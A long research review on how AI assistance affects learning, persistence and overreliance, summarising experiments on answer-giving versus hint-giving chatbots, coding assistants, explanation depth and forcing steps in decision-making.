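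Paid participants also got feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Together, payment and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, paid participants were right 64% of the time and unpaid ones 42%. With the chatbot, whose advice was wrong half the time, paid participants averaged 63%, so access to it no longer helped once people were trying hard.

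People who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often in the first experiment and were more likely to follow its mistakes. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out that an organisation is most at risk when the people keenest to use AI are also the least likely to question it. A system that gives help only on request will give most of it to these people unless something limits their requests.

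### When working alone starts to feel slow

Help can also change how people feel about later work. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments in which a total of 1,222 people solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could give them the answers. Everyone then got three more problems without the assistant and could skip them without penalty.

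| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effects measured in Experiment 1 are probably larger than the true effects. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve three by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 people from the comparison group and only six from the AI group, so more people who were weak at fractions probably remained in the AI group.

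Experiment 2 solved this problem by using an unassisted pretest to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank from 0.42 to 0.19 standard deviations, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment found clear differences in both correct answers and skipping.

In Experiment 2, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, 27% said they had used it mainly for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. When they later worked alone, those who had got answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had got hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the comparison group.

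People chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that answers caused the harm or that hints were harmless. Those who never used it solved 89% of the test problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to make anyone better at fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

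The participants also had little reason to persist, because they received a fixed payment however many problems they solved. This can't explain the differences on its own, since people without AI were paid the same way. But it may have made the differences larger than they would be for a student who needs to pass an exam.

The instructions may have contributed too. In Experiment 2, the researchers encouraged the comparison group to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the AI group to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. Some people in the AI group may have skipped problems later because the researchers had not asked them to make the same effort.

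The researchers suggest that quick answers from AI change how long people think a task should take, so working without it feels slow. Each request would then make the next one more attractive. They add that people who rarely work alone don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how much effort people expected to need or how capable they thought they were.

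Less practice could also explain some of the skipping. People who have copied answers may skip a problem because they don't know how to solve it, and one of the test's three fraction problems had already appeared during practice. This explanation fits the reading results less well, since answering five questions is unlikely to teach an adult much about reading.

### Students with free access to AI

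Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of AI use in ten years of data from ALEKS, a mathematics program. ALEKS did not add a chatbot, but students working on their own could use one in another window. They could easily paste in a word problem, but it was harder to hand over a problem that required them to read and manipulate a graph on the screen.

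In an analysis of 3.2 million interactions, students began to spend less time on word problems relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared. Over 11 quarters, the difference reached 26.9% among college students, 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade.

The researchers compared this with a placement test that decides which mathematics course a new college student can take. Students' time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems without supervision, but did not change under supervision. A general improvement in speed is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

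On a small set of randomly assigned questions in the supervised test, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had previously answered 60% correctly, they would now answer about 53% correctly. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. The supervised estimate is uncertain and compatible with a fall of 2% to 44%, but the opposite results are hard to explain without AI.

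The data do not show that the students who used AI were the ones who learned less. The researchers never observed AI use, and the study times and test results came from different groups of students. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on its product.

The results show that lower effort also occurs outside short experiments with paid volunteers, but its cause is less clear. Some students may have given in to temptation, others may have thought that reading a solution taught them enough, and others may have seen no value in the exercises. Age differences don't identify the cause, because older students have both more access to AI and more unsupervised work.

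The supervised response times are weak evidence against a lasting drop in students' persistence. If students had become less willing to work through word problems, they should have spent less time on them under supervision too. But the test affected their degree, so they had a strong reason to try hard, and comparing word and graph problems would not reveal a loss of patience that affected both equally.

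### Which remedy fits which cause

Researchers can separate temptation from misjudgment by asking people, before they start, whether they want the help button removed. People have a reason to say yes if they expect to give in and regret it, but not if they think the help is good for them. The chess players who wanted future training without tips may have included both people avoiding temptation and people who had discovered that the tips taught them little. Asking them before and after the training would have helped to distinguish the two groups.

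A person who is tempted to ask for too much help already knows it is bad for her, so telling her should have little effect. She needs either a price or delay that makes asking less immediately rewarding, or a way to switch help off in advance. Any price has to be low enough that she can still afford help when she is stuck.

If a user misjudges the benefit of asking for help, a price may reduce her useful requests as much as her harmful ones. She needs to see what she can do without the AI, for example through a short unassisted test after each topic. To judge individual answers, she needs feedback on whether they were right. Wharton Executive Education also recommends training people to notice when they are deferring and designing interfaces that flag uncertainty or ask users to pause and check. Shaw and Nave's experiments tested none of these.

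If AI has changed how much effort she expects to need, feedback on individual answers won't be enough. Regular work without AI could give her a more realistic idea of how long problems take and how often she can solve them. When she is about to give up on a problem after a minute, a program could also show her that most people need several. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that limits on use would help only a little, and that developers should build assistants to support users' long-term abilities as well as meet their immediate requests.

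Requiring the user to attempt a task before getting help could address all three causes. It makes the answer less immediate, shows her what she can do, and keeps her used to working alone. It is also harder to avoid than a delay, which she can simply wait out. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, essay writers who had to outline first showed no later loss in reasoning, which is some evidence that this approach can work.

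## Asking for answers, hints or explanations

How much a person learns from AI help depends on how often she asks and what she asks for. If she asks for a hint instead of a finished answer, she still has to solve most of the problem herself. She can get either from an ordinary chatbot by rewording her request.

One problem from a Turkish high school is to find the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The given line has a slope of 2/3, and parallel lines have the same slope, so the new line is y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0.

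| Form of help | What the assistant gives | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answer | 2x − 3y + 13 = 0 | Copy it |
| Worked step | The given line has a slope of 2/3 | Use the slope to write and simplify the new equation |
| Hint | A question about the slopes of parallel lines | Find the slope and do every later step |
| Concept explained | What slope means and why parallel lines share it | Apply the idea to these numbers |
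| Check of her attempt | Her slope of 2 is wrong, because she read it off before rearranging the equation | Correct the slope and finish |

The table shows the minimum a student has to do with each kind of help. She can learn a lot from a complete solution if she studies it, for example by working out why it is right. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which worked solutions written by ChatGPT led to a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help.

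### A tutor that withheld the answer

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that gave answers with one that didn't. Nearly 1,000 students at the Turkish school took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and exam both counted towards students' grades.

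The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had only the textbook and their notes. The other two also had a GPT-4 chat window, with one group using a version called GPT Base and the other using GPT Tutor. The table shows average scores out of 100, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
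| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Compared with the textbook group, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam, a loss of about five points, or 0.19 standard deviations. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Their exam result is compatible with anything from a loss of three points to a gain of two, so the tutor avoided the harm but didn't teach them noticeably more than the textbook did.

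The two versions differed only in their prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a language model. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, includes an example of each prompt. The GPT Base prompt contained the problem and a request to tutor the student and follow her instructions carefully. If she asked for an answer, the model usually gave her one.

The GPT Tutor prompt also contained material from teachers: one or more correct solutions to each problem, the mistakes students were likely to make, and how to respond to them. The model was told never to give the full solution. It could not help until the student had shown her work and said where she was stuck. It then had to explain any mistake and start with as little information as possible. It could add more if she still struggled, but could go no further than giving the next step. It could tell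 her whether her answer was right, but if she had reached a right answer without guidance, it had to ask her to explain it.

Because the researchers introduced all these safeguards together, the experiment can't show which of them prevented the loss. It may have been enough to withhold answers, to require an attempt first, or to use the teachers' solutions. The solutions could have mattered a great deal, because GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times.

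Bastani and colleagues think that students were harmed mainly by copying answers, not by learning the chatbot's mistakes. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students who read the steps should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students also did not do clearly worse on exam problems when GPT Base had tended to make reasoning errors on the matching practice problem.

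The researchers' estimates suggest that copying did most of the harm. They imply an exam loss of about 3.5 points on problems where GPT Base never made a mistake, and about two more points from its errors. But the 3.5-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero, so a chatbot that gave answers without errors might have done less damage, or none.

### Removing safeguards one at a time

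*Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026) reports a later trial of a simpler set of safeguards, with 583 students in 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. According to *The Answer Machine*, a blog review of the working paper, some students practised with a search engine, others with standard ChatGPT, and others with a guided version. The guided version used the same model, prompted in about 200 words to break the problem down, supply essential background and leave the final answer to the student.

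On a paper exam without tools, students who had practised with standard ChatGPT scored 4.18 points lower than those who had used the search engine, despite scoring 7.14 points higher in practice. Students who had used the guided version scored 9.23 points higher than the search group, and therefore 13.41 points higher than the standard ChatGPT group. The review reports that the effects lasted for weeks.

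The guided prompt seems to have worked without teachers' solutions, which makes it less likely that they are essential. But the prompt also broke down the problem and gave background, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the answer.

Students with the guided version also spent about half a minute longer on each problem. Each extra minute of practice with it was associated with 4.3 more exam points, while extra time with standard ChatGPT brought no detectable gain. Even if the extra time caused these gains, half a minute would explain only about two of the 13 points, so most of the difference would have to come from how students used their time.

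The guided version helped most when students already knew the course material and had experience with chatbots. That fits research on expertise reversal, because people with more knowledge need less support, and a chatbot that withholds the answer gives less. It may also help explain why GPT Tutor did not improve exam scores. Its users were high-school students who may have known little of the material, since the textbook group averaged only 28 out of 100 during practice.

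*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026) comes closer to testing the single safeguard of requiring users to try first. Data science students practised by writing hints for other people's faulty programs. One group saw a hint from GPT before writing their own, another wrote a hint first and then revised it after seeing GPT's, and a third had no AI. Among students with similar prior knowledge, those who saw the AI's hint first averaged 4.75 on a later test, compared with 5.67 for those who tried first and 5.70 for those without AI.

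The same help therefore seemed to do less harm when students tried the exercise first. But these averages come from groups of only 15 to 20 students, and those who tried first also spent more time on the exercise because they wrote each hint twice. Even with the extra work, they did no better than students who never saw the AI's hints.

### Six ways to use a coding assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave programmers free access to an AI assistant and observed what they asked it for. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio and could use instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. All 52 then took a quiz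 without AI.

The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but everyone in it completed the second task, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain faults in code. The researchers suggest that people without AI learned to do this by making mistakes and fixing them. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Their explanation is plausible because some of the errors involved the Trio concepts that the quiz tested, but the researchers did not plan the comparison of question types in advance.

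From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
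| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeated debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The table is weak grounds for advising people to have the AI write the code and ask it questions afterwards. The 86% score for that pattern is the average of two people. More importantly, people chose their own patterns, so the scores may reflect differences between the people. A developer who is curious about Trio will probably ask more conceptual questions and also remember more of the answers. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes in its summary of the study that the analysis of patterns "does not draw a causal link" to learning.

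The four people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored lowest. They may have learned little because the AI solved their problems for them, or they may have kept asking because they understood little from the start. In the second case, a different way of asking might not have helped.

The 12 people in the three best patterns of AI use averaged about 69%, two points above the average for everyone without AI. This comparison favours the AI users because it includes only the more successful half of them. If asking for explanations had improved learning beyond what people managed alone, we might expect a larger lead. The result fits better with good use preventing a loss in learning than with it producing a gain, though 12 people are too few to be sure.

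The four people who increasingly relied on the AI provide a slightly better clue. They asked it questions during the first task but handed over the second, and they scored poorly largely because they had mastered none of the second task's concepts. Since the same people did both tasks, differences in ability or motivation can't easily explain why they learned less from the second. But the second task may have been harder, which could explain both why they handed it over and why they learned little from it.

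Copying code by hand didn't seem to help. Nine people pasted the AI's code and nine others typed it out. Those who typed took longer but scored about the same on the quiz. A rule that forces users to retype an answer would probably waste their time.

The instructions may have encouraged people to delegate. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and asked them to work as fast as possible. Even so, 21 of the 25 AI users whose recordings were available asked for at least one explanation. Developers under less time pressure might ask for more explanations, while developers with a deadline and no quiz afterward might ask for fewer.

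### When a chatbot could write the whole essay

Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates ordinary ChatGPT with no safeguards, and on average these students learned more than students without AI. The estimated gain on the first test was 0.25 standard deviations in the March 2026 draft of the paper and 0.27 in a July discussion paper version. Estimates of the gain a week later range from 0.20 to 0.27.

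Some of the gain on the first test probably came from cheating. About 17% of the students who had been allowed to use AI broke the rules during that test, for example by looking things up, compared with 5% of the others. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most about a third of the gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the gain a week later, because that test had new questions.

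The students could ask for a finished essay, and some did. In the July paper's estimates, students who had the AI do the work scored 0.54 standard deviations above the comparison group on the first essay, but only 0.02 above it when they wrote alone a week later.

Surprisingly, these students scored higher than the comparison group on the knowledge tests, by 0.33 standard deviations at first and 0.19 a week later, although the second difference could easily be due to chance. The tests covered the topic rather than essay writing, and a student can learn about gene editing by reading an essay that an AI wrote. By contrast, a student who copies the equation of a line doesn't practice the skill that the exam tests.

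Like the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study, these students chose how to use the AI. Only about 70 used it, so the exact scores for each group deserve little weight.

Chatbot explanations are not always better than what people can find themselves. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who learned about a topic with ChatGPT to people who used Google. The ChatGPT group scored 11.62 on a knowledge test and the Google group 12.86, a difference that could be due to chance. One participant complained that ChatGPT suggested sources of protein as if everyone ate meat. Someone who asks for an explanation may get only one view of a subject and not know what it leaves out.

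### What students ask for at home

In the essay experiment, students worked in a supervised room and had little else to do. AI access did not change how long they spent on the task, but it shifted some of that time from writing to reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that students working on their own may instead use AI to finish sooner.

That seems to have happened in Chinese secondary schools. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, compared students before and after they began using AI with students who had not yet started. PPC Land reports that the study followed 26,811 students for 30 months. AI use raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by about a third, but scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%.

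About 80% of the AI users spent very little time on homework but got high marks, which suggests that the AI was doing their homework. Strömberg and colleagues found most of the loss in this group. Students who used AI but spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little.

The students decided when to start using AI and how, so a student who was already losing interest in school might have started using it for that reason. The size of the study doesn't remove this problem. But the study does suggest that answer-seeking is much more common at home than in experiments where people know a test is coming.

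Most of these studies used models that are now old. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) repeated the basic comparison with GPT-4.5, which is newer than the models in the other experiments but no longer current. Students with the chatbot performed better on the programming task than students who could use only a search engine, but they retained less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference in learning between studies using ChatGPT-3.5 and studies using ChatGPT-4.

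Current models could change the results in either direction. They make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT Base did, so the solutions a student studies will usually be correct. But they can also complete much larger tasks without the student's help. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which write and test programs with little human involvement, to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their study did.

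### Control or finished answers?

The trials by Bastani, Li and their colleagues suggest that letting students choose when to get help is not what harms their learning. Students with either kind of chatbot decided when to ask and what to type. The researchers varied what the chatbot could give them, and exam scores were about five points higher with the safeguards in one trial and 13 points higher in the other. If being free to ask at any time were enough to cause the harm, it should have affected the students with hints too.

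The safeguards took away some control, because students could no longer choose to receive the finished answer. The trials therefore support limiting that form of help when the aim is to learn, but neither tested letting the system decide when help arrives.

Finished answers are not always harmful. People learned from ChatGPT's worked solutions, and the essay writers gained knowledge even though they could get a complete essay on request. The losses appeared when the answer replaced practice in the tested skill, and even then a student could avoid some of the loss by studying the answer. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who said they had used the assistant for answers later did worse alone than those who had used it for hints, although both groups had chosen how to use it.

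Control could still make finished answers more harmful, because it lets people decide which problems to skip. The chess players lost the most when they asked for the best move in positions that were difficult but within their reach. To test this in mathematics, researchers could let some students request finished answers and give others the same number of answers on randomly chosen problems. If the students who chose learned less, their choices would account for part of the harm.

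Students may not pick the safer form of help even when they think it is better. In Li, Liu and Ye's trial, students rated the guided chatbot as more useful for learning than standard ChatGPT but used the standard version 12.9% more. Some commercial chatbots now have study modes that guide users instead of giving answers straight away. When such a mode is optional, it can help only the people who keep it on.

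## Letting users set how much explanation they see

How much explanation is useful depends on its purpose. An explanation can teach the user something she will need later or help her decide whether to accept a recommendation now.

Suppose an AI assistant in a hospital recommends half the usual dose of an antibiotic because the patient's kidneys are working poorly. A full explanation of how kidneys clear drugs from the blood would teach a medical student why doctors reduce doses. But the recommendation may be wrong, for instance because the assistant relied on a week-old blood test and the kidneys have since recovered. Even if every sentence of the explanation is accurate, it could make the wrong dose look right. To catch the mistake, a doctor mainly needs the test result and its date.

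### Explanations that teach

Expertise reversal applies to written explanations too. The statistics experiment, with 93 students, found a reversal for applying knowledge but not for remembering it. The researchers created the difference in expertise by randomly giving some students an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations, so differences in ability or motivation can't easily explain the result. But these students were experts only in the weak sense that they had read a better introduction than the others.

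An explanation can also replace the learner's own attempt to explain. Schworm and Renkl, in *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, taught 80 student teachers how to design worked examples for mathematics and physics. Half had to explain in writing, 13 times, why one example was better designed than another. Half of those who wrote explanations and half of those who didn't could click a button to hear an expert's explanation, which made four groups of 20.

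Access to explanations raised student teachers' average test score from 20.4 to 22.8 out of 34 when they had no writing task, but lowered it from 25.8 to 23.9 when they had one. Those with access also wrote fewer explanations of their own, about 17 points compared with 20, and student teachers who wrote more tended to score higher.

The student teachers decided when to open an explanation, and on average they opened one only about four times. How often they opened one was unrelated to their scores. Knowing that an explanation was a click away may have been enough to make them try less, though the groups were small.

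Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from explanations that come with a recommendation. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each fact they needed, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, came up three times: in a question before the help, in one with the help and in one afterwards. The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

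improvement = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who goes from 60% to 70% correct has made a quarter of the possible improvement, or 0.25. The table shows the results of three experiments with 740 people in total.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards if people learned only whether they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
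| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation clearly improved later answers. A repeat of the experiment had the same result. A person can simply pick a meal the AI recommends, but if she is told only that avocados contain a lot of fat, she has to find the avocado and work out what that means for her choice.

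Answering first did not help people learn, which surprised the researchers. But in all three experiments, people learned well (0.32 to 0.35) when they answered without AI, then found out whether they were right and read the same explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice from an AI.

The simulated AI never made a mistake, and the final questions came within minutes, so the experiments don't show how well the design works with a fallible assistant or how long the learning lasts. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from explanations alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26).

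The result suggests that many depth settings vary the wrong thing. They always show the answer and let the user choose how many reasons come with it. A medical student who wants to learn might do better with a setting that gives the reasons for a drug dose but not the dose itself.

### Explanations that help people judge advice

An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but it often fails because people don't examine it. One response is cognitive forcing, which adds a step, such as a delay or a checklist, that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think.

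In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, giving their own answer, or waiting 30 seconds.

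| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | One of the three forcing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but they still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. It barely changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, it lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. Forcing is therefore worth using mainly where accepting bad advice does more damage than rejecting good advice.

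Of the three steps, the button came closest to user control, but it showed the suggestion and the explanation together, so people could not choose how much explanation to see. The three steps also didn't differ reliably from one another. This favourable result for help on request doesn't contradict the chess trial, because here the people without a button saw the advice every time.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people skip an explanation when checking it takes about as much work as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

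In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people shown the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but were no better than having no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

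People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer perfectly would raise expected earnings by 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower rate, which is too little to get most people to study a large maze.

For the antibiotic, the length of the explanation matters less than how quickly a doctor can check it. A link to the blood test is short and easy to check, while three paragraphs about kidneys take longer to read and don't reveal that the test is out of date.

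Experiments with language models show similar problems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Average accuracy |
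|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, although people opened one only about a quarter of the time. Most people in a pilot study had got these questions wrong, which helps explain why participants accepted so many wrong answers even without an explanation. However, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can increase trust even when they support an answer only weakly.

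*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no effect of explanations on decision accuracy, although people followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation.

### Why people may choose the wrong depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In their research, people were confident they knew how a zip or a bicycle works until they had to explain it in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result for AI, in which people who read explanations of a system's decisions felt they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

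A user who chooses how much explanation she sees has to judge when she has understood enough. If she feels she understands before she does, she will stop too soon. Asking for more explanation may not help, because a longer one can strengthen that feeling without improving her judgment.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of a language model's explanations affects people's confidence in its answers. In their experiments, 301 people estimated how likely the answers were to be correct. Some people saw the model's normal explanations, while others saw a mix of long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

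People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have been more confident in the right one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers about 75% of the time or more, so the explanations left out useful information.

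How certain the model sounded mattered more than how long its explanation was. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling which answers were right. Their own answers did not improve, probably because most of them didn't know the subjects well enough to find better ones. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old.

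An explanation also makes users less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which is the usual way to control how much detail a chatbot gives. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people wanted to ask one after 71% of right answers without an explanation or sources, and after 28% of right answers with an explanation. For wrong answers, the figure fell from 65% to 28%, so people who saw an explanation were no more likely to want to follow up when the answer was wrong.

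People's ratings of explanations are also a poor guide to whether those explanations help them spot wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which the AI had answered wrongly. Participants rated explanations that argued only for the AI's answer as helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind. Yet they accepted 58% of the wrong answers with these explanations, 54% with no explanation, and 47% with arguments for and against the answer. Each kind of explanation had only 25 participants, so the exact order is uncertain.

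Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found a similar gap in learning. Students who used a standard chatbot believed they had understood a lot but learned the least. Guided hints led to the largest gains. Ratings therefore need careful interpretation when they are a study's main result. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, explanations written by a language model made people trust an AI more and feel they understood its decisions better.

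Explanations can give people some real understanding of a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that people predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions better after seeing its explanations, though the gain depended on how the researchers wrote the questions. But predicting a model's answer is different from knowing whether it is right.

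### What a novice and a specialist need

Palod and colleagues also asked participants how well they knew each problem. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly.

| What they saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Arguments for the answer | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 62% | 64% | 57% |
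| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 64% | 62% | 59% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation or a short summary. Everyone else did better with an explanation, although the most useful kind varied. This resembles expertise reversal, but people who were sure of an answer are not specialists, and the first column probably rests on few judgments.

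In the hospital, a specialist who knows the drug could compare the recommendation with her own view and check the blood test. A medical student who has no reliable view of her own might benefit more from arguments on both sides. For example, poor kidney function is a reason to reduce the dose, but the blood test is a week old.

The simplest design gives both of them the same explanation every time. Nobody has to estimate their skill, and neither can hide a warning. But the specialist has to read or skip text she doesn't need, and she may get used to skipping it. *Less or More* (2025), which tested explanations on very small screens, found that any explanation slowed people down, but structured ones took less time than ordinary text. People were less satisfied when the system adapted how it presented the structured explanations than when it always showed them, although their understanding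 did not differ detectably.

A short answer that users can expand should save specialists time. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes systems that hide explanations by default so that clinicians can open them when they disagree with the AI. When they agree, the AI's answer serves as confirmation.

A rough calculation shows why this suits specialists better. Suppose the assistant decides for 100 patients whether to reduce the dose and is right for 90. Working alone, a specialist would also be right for 90, and a student for 60. Assume that their mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, and that each opens an explanation only when she disagrees with it.

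| Reader | Explanations opened | Assistant's mistakes among them | Assistant's mistakes left unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 18 | 9 | 1 |
| Student who decides before seeing the advice | 42 | 6 | 4 |
| Student who sees the advice and adopts it | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Half of the specialist's disagreements with the assistant reveal a mistake by the assistant, so opening an explanation is a good use of her time. For the student who decides first, only one disagreement in seven reveals a mistake by the assistant. In the other six, the student is wrong, and the explanation can correct her. The student who adopts the advice never disagrees, so she doesn't examine any explanations. In practice, difficult patients will probably mislead both the specialist and the assistant, so the specialist will probably miss more than one mistake.

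A system could also estimate the user's expertise and set the depth of explanation without waiting for a click. *ExPerT* (2026) presents a system that estimates expertise from how the user words and types a question. The system reorganises explanations for novices to avoid abstract ideas, gives intermediate users reasoning they can apply to other cases, and uses formal theory for experts.

An assistant's estimate of how much a user knows can be wrong. A student may copy technical terms from a patient's record, and a specialist in a hurry may type a vague question. Expertise also varies by topic, so a heart surgeon may need a beginner's explanation of an unusual infection. A mistaken estimate does less harm if the user can see and change the setting, but a student who doesn't know what she's missing may not correct it.

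A novice may also need different content as well as simpler language. In *Fostering active processing of instructional explanations* (2011), 77 people learned about the movement of the Earth's plates. Those who knew little learned more when the explanations pointed out their misunderstandings, while those who knew more benefited from the explanations either way. To identify a misunderstanding, a system needs evidence of what the user thinks, and the way she types is weak evidence.

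Requiring an attempt before showing the explanation provides better evidence. If the student must enter a dose and a reason, the system can respond to her mistake. Her answer can also disagree with the assistant's, which in the example would lead her to examine six of its ten mistakes instead of none.

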